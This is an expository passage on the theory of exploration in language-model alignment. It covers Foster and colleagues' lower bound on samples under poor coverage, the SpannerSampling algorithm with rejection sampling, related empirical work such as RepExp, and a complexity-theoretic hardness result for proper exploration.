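Foster and colleagues then asked whether any algorithm could need few labels and few samples when coverage is poor. Their Theorem 2.1 rules this out in the worst case. Take any numbers C* and Y of at least 2, and suppose that an algorithm with the strong sampling oracle succeeds on every problem that meets these conditions:

- The parameter set is the unit ball in d dimensions, meaning all θ of length at most 1.
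- The assumptions of the linear softmax setting hold with R_max = B = 1.
- The coverage coefficient is at most C*.
- There are at most Y possible responses.

Then either

T_data ≥ Y/8

or, for some constant c > 0 that does not depend on the problem,

T_comp ≥ c · min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*}

The proof sets the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ to 1/4, and a stricter target can only take more queries.

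A learner cannot collect Y/8 ratings for text, because there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. So in practice the bound on T_comp applies.

The first term in the minimum, exp(β²d/2), comes from searching for the right parameters. When d is at least 1/β³, this term is at least exp(1/(2β)), and the bound depends only on coverage and β. With R_max = 1, exp(1/(2β)) is the square root of the cap on C_cov. The formal theorem is therefore weaker than the paper's informal summary, which uses the full cap, exp(R_max/β). At β = 0.1, exp(1/(2β)) is about 148 and the full cap is about 22,000.

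### One hidden response

The proof constructs a problem with a single prompt. One of the Y responses is a null response with reward 0 and a feature vector of zeros. The problem's designer picks another response, y*, uniformly at random and hides it among the rest. The designer also picks a random direction θ*, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The rest of the problem is as follows:

| Response | Base probability | Features | Reward |
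|---|---|---|---|
| Null response | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden response y* | p | θ* | 1 |
| Each of the others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here p is the larger of 1/C* and exp(−1/(2β)). Since p is at least 1/C*, the coverage coefficient is at most C*. Since p is also at least exp(−1/(2β)), the optimal KL-regularized reward is at least 1/2. If the hidden response were too rare, the KL penalty for producing it often would use up most of the reward. The score of the hidden response under θ* is the product of θ* with itself, which is 1, so the scores equal the rewards and realizability holds.

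Until the learner comes across y*, each sampling query returns the null response with zero features, and each reward query returns 0. Foster and colleagues therefore compare the algorithm's real run with an imaginary run in which every query gets these null answers.

In the imaginary run, the final policy cannot depend on y*, so on average it gives y* a probability of only 1/(Y − 1). The optimum is at least 1/2 and the policy's reward comes from y* alone, so to come within 1/4 of the optimum, the policy must give y* a probability of at least 1/4. When Y is at least 9, a policy that doesn't depend on y* does this at most half of the time.

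The algorithm must succeed in the real run with probability at least 3/4, so with probability at least 1/4 that run must include at least one answer that is not null. There are two ways to get one.

**Guessing responses.** The learner can submit its own responses for rating. Until the learner finds y*, each guess has a 1/(Y − 1) chance of being y*. If it makes fewer than Y/8 guesses, its total chance of guessing y* is at most about 0.14, which is not enough.

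**Searching over parameters.** With the strong oracle, the learner can also sample from π_θ for a θ of its choice. Let s be the overlap ⟨θ, θ*⟩, which is 1 if the learner has exactly the right direction and 0 if its direction is perpendicular to the right one. The chance of drawing the hidden response is

π_θ(y*) = p · exp(s/β) / [1 − p + p · exp(s/β)]

An overlap of β or less raises the weight of y* by at most a factor of e, about 2.72, so the chance stays on the order of p. A larger overlap would help, but in high dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one. A θ chosen without knowledge of θ* has an overlap above β with probability at most exp(−β²d/2).

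Each sampling query therefore finds y* with probability at most a constant times [p + exp(−β²d/2)]. Guessing contributes at most 0.14 of the required 0.25, so the sampling queries must contribute the rest. This takes at least on the order of 1/[p + exp(−β²d/2)] sampling queries, which is the minimum in the theorem.

### The construction in numbers

In an example with β = 0.1, d = 1,000 and a C* of at least 149, exp(β²d/2) and exp(1/(2β)) both equal exp(5), or about 148. The hidden response has a probability of p = exp(−5), about 0.0067, under the base model and 0.993 under the optimal policy. C_cov is about 147. The base model's KL-regularized reward is 0.007 and the optimum is 0.501.

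The next table shows what the learner would gain from choosing a good θ of length 1 and how unlikely it is to choose one by chance.

| Overlap with θ* | Chance that one draw is the hidden response | Upper limit on the chance that a random direction overlaps at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.0067 |
| 0.3 | 12% | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

If the learner tries a new random direction for each draw, it finds the hidden response only about 5% more often than it would by sampling from the base model. It also cannot improve its direction step by step, because a null response looks the same whether the overlap was 0 or 0.1.

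Finding a response with a nonzero feature vector takes 148 draws from the base model on average. A 3/4 chance of success takes about 205 draws, and a 95% chance takes about 443. A learner that rates every response would need as many ratings, but one that checks the features first can wait for a nonzero vector and query the reward only once. If feedback is noiseless, that query returns 1, the highest possible reward. The feature vector is θ*, so the learner can output the optimal policy.

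Drawing a hundred or so samples takes little compute, but the number needed grows quickly as β falls. In the table below, d = 1/β³ in each row, and C* is large enough not to matter.

| β | d | Base probability of the hidden response | Average number of draws | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.0067 | 148 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 0.000045 | 22,026 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 125,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 72 billion | 1 |

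### Why XPO does not contradict the theorem

XPO draws only two responses per round and needs few rounds, so it may seem to escape the bound. It would solve the hidden-response problem almost immediately. The first round probably produces two null responses, which carry no information about rewards. XPO then minimizes its bonus, the logarithm of the null response's probability under π_θ, which is lowest at θ = θ*. XPO therefore chooses θ* and draws the hidden response in the second round with probability 0.993.

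The difficulty is in the minimization. The null response's probability under π_θ is

π_θ(null) = (1 − p) / [1 − p + p · exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β)]

To compute π_θ(null), the learner would need to know the overlap with θ*, which the problem hides. Since the oracle returns no probabilities, the learner would have to estimate π_θ(null) by drawing many responses from π_θ and counting how many are null. For almost every θ, it would see only null responses until it had drawn on the order of 1/p of them. XPO's label bound assumes π_θ(null) is known, whereas T_comp includes the samples needed to estimate it.

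### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. An algorithm that must handle every problem with coverage up to C* will need many samples on some problem, but other problems with the same coverage may be easy. In the hidden-response problem, rating the common responses gives no information about the rare one. Suppose instead that the bare assertion in the three-response example has features (0, 0), the worked example (0.5, 0) and the proof (1, 0). Rating the assertion and the worked example shows that the first weight is 1. The learner can then use the strong oracle to sample from the resulting policy, which produces the proof 25.9% of the time. It needs about four draws on average to get the proof, instead of the 100 it would need from the base model.

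For linear softmax policies, the number of samples needed in the worst case is also not much more than the theorem requires. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses a number of samples polynomial in C_cov, and the number of ratings it needs does not depend on coverage.

Using a single prompt makes the result stronger, because the difficulty does not come from generalizing across prompts and the learner cannot avoid it by rewording the question. With real models, rewording sometimes helps. A base model that seldom offers a proof may do so readily when the prompt asks for one. If a problem included both prompts, the learner could sample the proof from the second and submit it for a rating under the first, and might then need far fewer samples than the first prompt's coverage suggests. But the theorem still holds for any algorithm that is supposed to work without a helpful second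 prompt.

The features must be unknown in advance, since a learner that knew them could find the hidden response y* without any sampling queries. If the features were known, this proof would still fail under a rule that only sampled responses can receive ratings, because the learner could read off θ*, pass it to the strong oracle and receive y* almost at once. With the weak oracle, it would still have to wait for the base model to produce y*.

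The proof also depends on withholding log-probabilities from the learner. Suppose the strong oracle also returned the log-probability of each response it draws. The learner could find p by setting θ to 0. It could then set one coordinate of θ to 1 and the others to 0, and use the probability of the null response to solve the formula above for that coordinate of θ*. Repeating this for each coordinate would recover all of θ* in about d + 1 queries, which at β = 0.02 is about 125,000 instead of 72 billion. From the base model's log-probabilities alone, the learner could find only p, so they would not help a learner with the weak oracle here. This is consistent with the lower bound of Huang and colleagues for self-improvement, where the learner sees probabilities but samples only from the base model.

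Finally, the oracle returns only whole responses, although a language model can also continue from any partial response, or prefix. A very rare response may consist of tokens that are each fairly common. For example, if the optimal policy doubles the probability of each of H tokens, C_cov is 2^H while the token-level coverage is only 2. Foster and colleagues show that a learner with prefix access can make its number of samples depend on token-level coverage instead, if the optimal policy also has a linear softmax form at every token.

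Prefix access is not enough without such a condition. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers a sampler that can draw the next token after any prefix and query a reward model on partial responses. In the worst case, the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the length of the response, even if the reward model is approximately right. In the hard case, with B possible tokens at each of T steps, a sampler that tries Q paths finds a good one with probability at most Q/B^(2T/3). With two tokens and 30 steps, it would have to try more than 500,000 paths to have an even chance.

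## SpannerSampling: saving labels by drawing more samples

Foster and colleagues designed the SpannerSampling algorithm to use few labels when coverage is poor. The learner draws many responses from the base model, examines their features, and requests ratings only for those that would provide new information.

The algorithm has two phases. In the first, the learner collects a limited set of rated pairs whose features cover most of what the optimal policy is likely to produce. In the second, it fits a reward model to the ratings, draws responses from the policy that this model implies, and has them rated to improve the model.

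### Phase one: rating only unfamiliar pairs

Since only differences in reward are sure to be linear in the features, the learner works with pairs of responses to the same prompt and describes each pair by its difference vector:

v = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)

It summarizes the pairs it has had rated in a d × d matrix:

Σ = λI + the sum of vvᵀ over all rated pairs

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that makes Σ invertible from the start. The learner measures how unfamiliar a new pair is by

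u(v) = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Suppose every pair rated so far had a difference vector of length 1 along the same axis. After n ratings, another such pair has u = 1/√(λ + n), which falls to about 0.1 after 100 ratings. A pair whose difference vector has length 1 along a perpendicular axis still has u = 1/√λ, because the ratings give no information about that direction.

For each of T_prompt prompts, the learner does the following:

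1. Draw a pair of responses from the base model and compute v.
2. If u(v) is at most a threshold ν, discard the pair and draw another, up to a limit of T_span pairs.
3. If u(v) is above ν, have both responses rated, add vvᵀ to Σ and go on to the next prompt.

In the earlier example with three responses to a question about a theorem, about 82% of pairs contain the same response twice. Their difference vector is zero, so the learner never requests a rating for them. Another 16% pair the bare assertion with the worked example. The learner requests ratings for these until it has enough data on that direction, and then discards them too. After that, it needs ratings only for pairs that include the proof, which are about one in 50.

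### Why the number of rated pairs has a limit

The proof that phase one needs few labels tracks the determinant of Σ, which grows as the learner gathers information. Adding vvᵀ to Σ multiplies the determinant by 1 + u(v)². The learner adds a pair only if u(v) exceeds ν, so after k rated pairs the determinant has grown by a factor of at least (1 + ν²)^k.

It cannot keep growing at that rate. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so difference vectors have length at most 2, and the determinant after k pairs is at most (λ + 4k/d)^d. Comparing the two bounds gives, for ν up to 1,

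k ≤ 2d · log(1 + 4k/(dλ)) / ν²

The left side grows in proportion to k and the right side only with the logarithm of k, so k can be at most d/ν², up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. This holds for any sequence of pairs, however many the learner draws. With d = 10 and ν = 0.1, d/ν² is 1,000, but with λ = 1 the full inequality allows about 17,700 pairs because of those two factors.

The same limit shows that the rated pairs cover enough of the optimal policy's responses. If T_prompt is much larger than d/ν², most prompts must yield no unfamiliar pairs in their T_span draws. For such a prompt, the base model produces an unfamiliar pair with probability at most about 1/T_span. The optimal policy makes any response at most C_cov times more likely than the base model does, so it produces an unfamiliar response with probability at most about C_cov/T_span. Drawing more pairs per prompt makes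 this bound arbitrarily small without requiring more labels.

In linear bandit theory, a spanner is a small set of actions whose features cover every direction. A learner that can only sample cannot find every direction, so Foster and colleagues settle for a set that covers the directions the optimal policy is likely to use.

### Phase two: fitting rewards and truncating scores

Phase two consists of T_exp rounds, each with five steps:

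1. Fit weights θ̂ by least squares to the reward differences of all rated pairs from both phases.
2. Take a new prompt and draw a comparison response y₂ from the base model.
3. Define the score s(y) of any other response y as ⟨θ̂, φ(x, y) − φ(x, y₂)⟩ if the pair (y, y₂) is familiar, meaning that u is at most ν. Otherwise, set s(y) to 0.
4. Draw a response y₁ from the policy that gives each y a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(s(y)/β).
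5. Have y₁ and y₂ rated and add them to the data.

The score estimates how much better y is than y₂. Truncation sets this score to zero in unfamiliar directions, which amounts to assuming that an unfamiliar response is exactly as good as y₂. The learner computes scores only for the responses it draws, so it does not have to list the others.

The threshold ν depends on how accurate least squares is. With high probability, the estimation error θ̂ − θ*, measured with the matrix Σ, is at most ε_stat, which is roughly R_max · √d. The error in a score is then at most u(v) · ε_stat, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Foster and colleagues set ν = β/ε_stat, so the score of every familiar response is correct to within β. Since the policy uses exp(s/β), the weight of a familiar response is wrong by a factor of at most e.

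With this choice of ν, the phase-one limit of d/ν² labels becomes about d²R_max²/β². Errors of up to β remain, which is too large if the goal is a more accurate policy. Phase two reduces these errors for the responses that the policy produces.

It does this quickly because a policy with small errors in its scores loses only about the average squared error divided by β. The squared errors over all of phase two add up to about d²R_max², apart from logarithms, so the average loss per round is about d²R_max²/(β · T_exp). The proof combines this with the cost of incomplete coverage in phase one. Without constants and logarithms, the average shortfall from the optimum is at most

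(R_max²/β) · [d²/T_exp + d²R_max²/(β² · T_prompt) + C_cov/T_span]

C_cov appears only in the fraction with T_span, so poor coverage can be offset by drawing more pairs per prompt.

At the end, the learner returns one of the T_exp policies at random. The guarantee covers their average, so the one returned could fall short by more than ε. Foster and colleagues note that the learner could instead estimate each policy's value and keep the best, but they leave this step out.

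### Rejection sampling

Step 4 requires a sample from a new policy, but the learner has only the weak oracle, which samples from the base model. Rejection sampling discards most of the base model's samples so that the remaining ones follow the new policy's distribution.

Let Z be the average of exp(s(y)/β) over responses from the base model. The new policy multiplies the base probability of y by exp(s(y)/β)/Z. If M is at least as large as the biggest of these factors, the learner can draw y from the base model and accept it with probability

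exp(s(y)/β) / (Z · M)

If the learner rejects y, it draws again. Accepted responses follow the new policy exactly, and the learner needs M draws on average to get one.

In the three-response example, with β = 0.25 and the correct scores, Z is 2.11 and the biggest factor is 25.9, for the proof. With M = 25.9, the probabilities are as follows:

| Response | Base probability | Chance of acceptance | Chance that a draw gives this response and is accepted | Share of accepted responses |
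|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.0165 | 0.426 |
| Worked example | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.0122 | 0.315 |
| Proof | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.259 |

The learner accepts 3.9% of its draws, or one in 25.9. The shares in the last column are the probabilities under the optimal policy.

In practice, Z is unknown, so the learner first draws N = 4M · log(4/δ) responses from the base model, where δ is now the failure probability allowed for this one draw, and estimates Z as their average weight. It then makes up to N further draws for the rejection step. If it accepts none of them, it returns an ordinary response from the base model. The total is at most 8M · log(4/δ) + 1 draws.

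A rough estimate of Z is enough. With high probability, the estimate is between one quarter of the true value and twice that value. An error in the estimate scales every response's acceptance probability equally, so it changes how long the learner waits but not which responses it tends to accept. The only danger is an acceptance probability above 1, and setting M to four times the largest factor prevents this.

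### Why truncation keeps the cost near C_cov

The biggest factor for the optimal policy is C_cov by definition, but a policy based on estimated scores could have a far larger one, because badly overestimating a single response is enough to produce it.

In the earlier example, a common response has reward 0 and a good one has reward 1 and base probability 0.1. At β = 0.1, C_cov is about 10. The base model might also produce a particular string of gibberish once in a billion draws. If the learner has never had anything like it rated, its least-squares fit could give the string a score of 2. The string's weight would then be exp(20), or about 485 million. The new policy would raise the string's probability by a factor of about 220,000, and rejection sampling would need an M of that size, even though the gibberish would make up only 0.02% of the policy's output.

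Truncation removes the false score, so the gibberish gets the same weight as the comparison response y₂. If y₂ is the common response with reward 0, the gibberish remains extremely rare. If y₂ is the good response, the gibberish's probability rises by a factor of about 10, which is C_cov.

The general proof works the same way. A familiar response has a weight within a factor e of its correct weight. An unfamiliar response gets the weight of y₂, whose factor under the optimal policy is at most C_cov. Truncation might also make Z too small, which would inflate every factor. But if familiar responses make up at least half of the optimal policy's output, Z is at least 1/(2e) of its correct value. Together, these steps bound every factor by 2e² · C_cov, or about 15 times C_cov. Phase one ensures that the condition on familiar responses holds for most prompts and most choices of y₂.

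Foster and colleagues set M = 8e² · C_cov, about 59 times C_cov, so the learner must know C_cov, or an upper bound on it, in advance. The general bound exp(R_max/β) always works, but it can be much higher than necessary.

### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

Theorem 3.1 states that SpannerSampling, with suitable settings, achieves an average shortfall of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Without constants and logarithms, it needs

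T_data ≈ d²R_max² / (β · min{ε, β})

T_comp ≈ C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · T_data²

The bound on samples is proportional to C_cov, which does not appear in the bound on labels. Besides sampling, the learner only has to solve least-squares problems, invert a d × d matrix and compute inner products. The total running time is therefore polynomial in d, C_cov, 1/ε, 1/β and log(1/δ), whereas XPO has no guarantee of polynomial running time.

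The next table gives the numbers for d = 10, β = ε = 0.1, R_max = 1 and C_cov = 148.

| Resource | Formula | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | d²R_max²/(β · min{ε, β}) | 10⁴ |
| Prompts | d²R_max⁴/(β³ε) | 10⁶ |
| Samples during training | C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · T_data² | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| Samples for each answer afterwards | C_cov | 148 |

Ten thousand labels is a realistic number, but drawing more than a trillion samples is impractical. At 200 tokens per response, the learner would have to generate about 300 trillion tokens to learn ten weights. "Efficient" here means polynomial rather than exponential, so an efficient algorithm may still be impractical to run. The theorem's figure is somewhat higher than necessary because squaring T_data introduces an extra factor of d². Multiplying the values of T_prompt and T_span that the proof requires gives about 10¹⁰ samples.

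The claim that SpannerSampling matches the lower bound on samples applies only to the dependence on C_cov. For d = 10 and β = 0.1, the lower bound is trivial because its term exp(β²d/2) is about 1.05. With the same β and d = 1,000, the lower bound is about 148 samples, up to a constant, while the upper bound in Theorem 3.1 is about 10²⁰. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial factors can be improved.

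Whether SpannerSampling needs fewer labels than XPO depends on the relative sizes of ε and β. XPO's bound is about d²/ε² when R_max = 1, which equals SpannerSampling's bound when ε = β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, SpannerSampling needs about 10⁵ labels and XPO about 10⁶, because SpannerSampling's loss depends on squared errors. But for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, phase one of SpannerSampling alone can take 10⁶ labels, while XPO's bound is 10⁴.

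The algorithm applies directly to a model that writes token by token, since H token draws make one response of H tokens. But if the reward is a sum over positions and each position has its own d weights, the learner has to estimate dH weights, and the number of labels grows by a factor of H². With H = 100, the 10⁴ labels in the table become 10⁸.

### The cost of using the policy

SpannerSampling never changes the base model. The policy it returns consists of the base model, the fitted weights and the matrix Σ. Each answer from this policy requires running rejection sampling again, which takes about C_cov samples.

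The constants are large here too. With C_cov = 148, M is about 8,700. If T_exp is 10,000 and the learner allows each draw a failure probability of 1/T_exp, as the algorithm prescribes, estimating Z takes about 370,000 samples and the full procedure takes at most 740,000. The learner has to estimate Z again for each new prompt.

Because of truncation and rejection sampling, the responses that SpannerSampling sends for rating also do not come from linear softmax policies. This is improper exploration in the technical sense, and Foster and colleagues prove that the freedom to explore with policies outside the linear softmax class matters for efficient computation.

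### Hidden states as features

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) turned the idea behind phase one into RepExp, a method for real models. They describe it as a "simplified, practical adaptation" of the theoretical algorithm. The method is meant to find a correct response to a question that has a verifier, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, with as few calls to the verifier as possible.

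RepExp builds its features from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes next-token probabilities. It averages the last layer's hidden state over all tokens of a response, compresses the result to 512 numbers and subtracts the mean over all responses to the question. Averaging over tokens made the method more than twice as sample-efficient as using only the final token.

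The learner draws a pool of 6,400 responses to each question, or 8,192 for AIME 2025 competition problems. It picks one at random, then repeatedly adds the response with the largest value of hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where h is the response's feature vector and Σ summarizes those already picked. This value is the square of u from phase one. RepExp takes the most unfamiliar response in the pool instead of applying a threshold, and it does not fit a reward model or use the verifier's results to choose the next one.

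Tuyls and colleagues compared this with picking responses from the same pool at random. They tested models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families on mathematics, programming and arithmetic puzzles:

- With Qwen-2.5-14B, RepExp improved the number of verifier calls before the first correct answer by more than 50% on four of the five tasks.
- Stronger models benefited more. With weak models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, RepExp brought no gain or made things worse, perhaps because their hidden states are less informative.
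- The gains were largest on hard questions. On the hardest arithmetic puzzles, Phi-4 needed about a third as many verifier calls.
- RepExp did not help when the researchers drew the pool at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random. They suspect that incoherent responses look novel without being correct.

This last result points to a weakness of choosing responses by novelty alone. A method limited to a few dozen verifier calls may use all of them on nonsense. SpannerSampling would also request labels for strange responses, but it can stop once their directions are familiar, and with enough labels it still learns the rewards.

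The researchers also state that RepExp is no more compute-efficient than ordinary sampling, because the learner has to generate the whole pool first. The saving is worthwhile only when checking a response takes far more time or money than generating one. They give the example of protein design, where laboratory tests are slow. They generated 2,048 protein sequences for each length in a range and counted a sequence as plausible if a structure-prediction program gave it high confidence scores. RepExp took 6.7 tries on average to find a plausible sequence, compared with 240.3 for random selection. The experiment used the prediction program in place of laboratory tests, so it does not show that the selected proteins would work.

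Tuyls and colleagues then used the same measure of novelty in training. They started from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They gave each response a small bonus reward for differing from the others in its group. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way and tested it on problems from AIME 2024. With 80 attempts per problem, it solved as many problems as a model trained with GRPO alone did with 256. Each training step took about 1.37 times as long, because the bonus requires an extra pass through the base model to compute the features.

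This is weaker support for the theory than the selection experiments. The verifier rates all eight responses in every group, so the method saves no labels during training. The researchers also gave no bonus when every response in the group was wrong, because giving one hurt performance. These are the questions the model rarely answers correctly, where active exploration should matter most according to the theory.

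### Cheaper rejection sampling

Rejection sampling takes a lot of computation, even when the learner already knows the rewards. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation for models that generate their output in several steps. The target is again the optimal policy π*.

Their sampler accepts or rejects after each step instead of waiting for a complete response. It needs a value function, a second model that estimates how promising an intermediate state is. The value of a state is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible continuations from it. In the simplest version, the sampler accepts a new state with probability exp(value − b), where b is the largest possible value. If most states have values far below b, it rejects nearly every proposal. In the worst case it needs about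 exp(2b) proposals per step, and b grows as β falls.

Madhow and colleagues replace the fixed b with a learned threshold that depends on the current state. The threshold is low in unpromising states, so the sampler accepts a reasonably good next step instead of waiting for an excellent one that is unlikely to come. They choose the threshold so that the value of the next state exceeds it with probability at most δ, which the user sets. When the value does exceed it, the acceptance probability would be above 1 and has to be capped at 1, so the sampler produces the best continuations slightly too rarely. They prove a bound on the resulting error. A larger δ makes sampling faster but less exact.

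In a two-dimensional test problem where the base model reached the rewarded region about once in a thousand samples, plain rejection sampling took 69 times as much computation as drawing one ordinary sample, and the new method took 5.5 times as much. Both methods missed the true target to some extent because of errors in the value function.

They also tested LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The prompt asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences start with the letters A, B and C, and the reward was the fraction of these conditions that the story met.

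| Method | Average reward | Cost relative to one ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best of two samples | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Plain rejection sampling | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned thresholds | 0.917 | 1.59 |

The two rejection methods in the table use a penalty of 0.1, and their rewards differ by no more than the margin of error. The saving is large, but the task is easy because the base model already meets most of the conditions. The experiment therefore gives little information about text for which C_cov is large.

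The method is consistent with the lower bound on samples because it has access that the sampling oracle does not provide. It can stop at an intermediate state and redraw the next step, and it relies on a value function trained on outputs whose rewards are already known. If good responses are so rare that the training outputs contain none, the value function cannot learn where they are, and the learner must find the first ones some other way.

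## Computation that sample counts leave out

SpannerSampling spends nearly all its time drawing samples, so T_comp is a good guide to how long it runs. T_comp is not a good guide for every algorithm, because the framework does not count the calculations a learner makes between queries.

Foster and colleagues prove that these uncounted calculations can be the main obstacle. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns algorithms that, like XPO, explore by training a policy and sampling from it. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no such algorithm can run in polynomial time while using few labels, even if it is allowed to draw enough samples to make up for poor coverage.

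### Proper exploration

An algorithm explores properly if every response it submits for rating is a draw from some policy π_θ in its own class. It may use everything it has seen so far to choose a new θ for each draw, but it may not look at a draw before deciding whether to have it rated, because the rated responses would then no longer follow any π_θ.

Any method that picks its exploring policy by minimizing a training loss is proper. In round t, such a method computes

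π_t = the policy π in the class with the smallest loss L_t(π)

where L_t can depend on all the data so far. The minimizer belongs to the class by construction. A cleverer exploration bonus changes which member of the class the learner samples from, but it cannot take the learner outside the class. Online DPO and XPO both explore properly. XPO's comparison response comes from the base model, which is the member with θ = 0.

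SpannerSampling explores improperly in both phases, because it selects pairs by their features in the first and samples from truncated policies in the second.

### What Theorem 4.1 rules out

The theorem sets R_max = 1 and allows every θ whose d coordinates lie between −1 and 1. If the conjecture holds, no proper algorithm can meet all three of these bounds on every problem in this setting:

- The number of labels is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ.
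- The number of sampling queries is polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.
- The running time is polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

When R_max = 1, the coverage coefficient is at most exp(1/β), so the second and third bounds allow the learner enough samples and time for even the worst coverage. The learner also has the strong oracle. SpannerSampling meets all three bounds with only the weak oracle.

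| Algorithm | Explores properly | Few labels even with poor coverage | Running time polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| XPO | Yes | Yes | No, if the conjecture holds |
| SpannerSampling | No | Yes | Yes |

The conjecture is the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Under the hypothesis, no randomized algorithm running in time 2^o(n) can accept each satisfiable formula with n clauses with probability at least 1/2 and never accept an unsatisfiable one. Time 2^o(n) grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. The hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because an algorithm that met these conditions in 2^√n steps would refute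 the hypothesis but would be compatible with P ≠ NP.

### A logic puzzle in the features

The proof shows that a proper algorithm within all three bounds could solve a logic puzzle called Max-k-DNF too quickly. The puzzle has d true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause specifies values for k of the variables, and an assignment satisfies the clause only if it matches all k. The aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible.

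Foster and colleagues turn any such puzzle into an alignment problem that has a single prompt, a null response, and one response for each clause.

| Response | Base probability | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Null response | 1 − exp(−1/β) | All zero |
| Response for one clause | exp(−1/β)/m | 1/k for each variable that must be true, −1/k for each that must be false, 0 for the rest |

The hidden parameter θ* is a best assignment, with 1 for true and −1 for false, and the reward of a response is its score under θ*. (A small change to the features keeps the rewards between 0 and 1.)

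If the learner's θ satisfies a clause, that clause's response scores 1 and has weight exp(−1/β)/m · exp(1/β) = 1/m. Each wrong variable lowers the score by 2/k, which at small β makes the response's weight negligible. The table shows the effect for k = 3 and β = 0.05.

| Variables with the right value | Score | Weight, as a multiple of 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² |
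| 0 | −1 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The null response has a weight of almost 1. If θ satisfies 100 of 1,000 clauses, about 9% of draws from π_θ are clause responses. This share falls to at most about two in a million when θ satisfies no clauses, even if it gets two of the three variables right in every clause. The learner therefore gets no useful feedback until it finds a θ that satisfies many clauses.

For fractional parameters, one can read an assignment from the signs of θ. The total probability of the clause responses under π_θ is then at most

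2 · [fraction of clauses that the signs of θ satisfy + exp(−1/(βk))]

With three variables per clause, exploration would still be easy, since a random assignment satisfies an eighth of the clauses on average. The proof therefore uses k variables per clause, with k growing in proportion to log d. At k = 30, a random assignment has about a one-in-a-billion chance of satisfying a given clause. The proof also requires β to shrink as d grows, with 1/β increasing roughly as the cube of log d.

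### Running the learner with false rewards

Suppose someone has a proper algorithm that meets all three bounds and wants to solve a puzzle with it. They can compute π_θ for any θ from the clauses, so they can simulate the sampling oracle. They cannot simulate the rater, because the rewards depend on the unknown solution θ*. Foster and colleagues have the solver report a reward of 0 every time, which is correct for the null response.

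If every exploring policy gives the clause responses a total probability of at most 1/(4 · T_data), then with probability at least 3/4 the learner submits only null responses. In that case all the reported rewards are correct, so the algorithm is guaranteed to return a near-optimal policy. When many clauses can be satisfied together, such a policy produces clause responses fairly often, and the signs of its parameters satisfy many clauses.

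**Some exploring policy draws clause responses more often.** The reported rewards may then be wrong and the final policy useless. But because the algorithm is proper, the exploring policy is π_θ for some θ, and the signs of this θ satisfy on the order of a 1/T_data fraction of the clauses.

Either way, the person obtains a fairly good assignment. Under the conjecture, for any constant c > 1 and long enough clauses, it is hard even to distinguish a puzzle in which some assignment satisfies at least 1/d of the clauses from one in which no assignment satisfies more than 1/d^c. With T_data polynomial in d, the procedure above would distinguish them, contradicting the conjecture. With T_data as large as exp(1/β), an assignment that satisfies 1/T_data of the clauses would be useless for this, so the argument does not apply to Online DPO.

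The problem is hard even with plenty of samples. About m · log m · exp(1/β) draws from the base model are enough to see every clause, which gives the learner the entire puzzle. The learner could then try all 2^d assignments without making another sampling query, so T_comp would include none of this search.

### Why XPO gets stuck and SpannerSampling does not

XPO needs a great many samples to evaluate its objective in the hidden-response problem. Once it has seen the clauses in the puzzle, it can evaluate the objective for any θ, but it cannot find the minimum.

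If the first round yields two null responses, XPO again minimizes only its bonus, which is α times

log π_θ(null) = log(1 − exp(−1/β)) − log Z_θ

This means finding the θ with the largest Z_θ, the total weight of all responses. Z_θ is convex in θ, so it is largest at a corner of the cube. The cube has 2^d corners, one for each assignment, and at a corner Z_θ is almost exactly a constant plus the fraction of satisfied clauses. XPO's second policy is therefore a solution to the puzzle. Without the bonus, this difficulty disappears, because the DPO loss is convex in θ and a learner can minimize it by gradient descent.

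Xie and colleagues had already pointed out that the bonus makes the objective non-convex, even for policies this simple. They expected minimization to become harder as β falls, and noted that the objective becomes convex once β is roughly R_max or larger. Theorem 4.1 shows that, if the conjecture holds, no exact implementation of XPO runs in polynomial time on every linear softmax problem when β is small.

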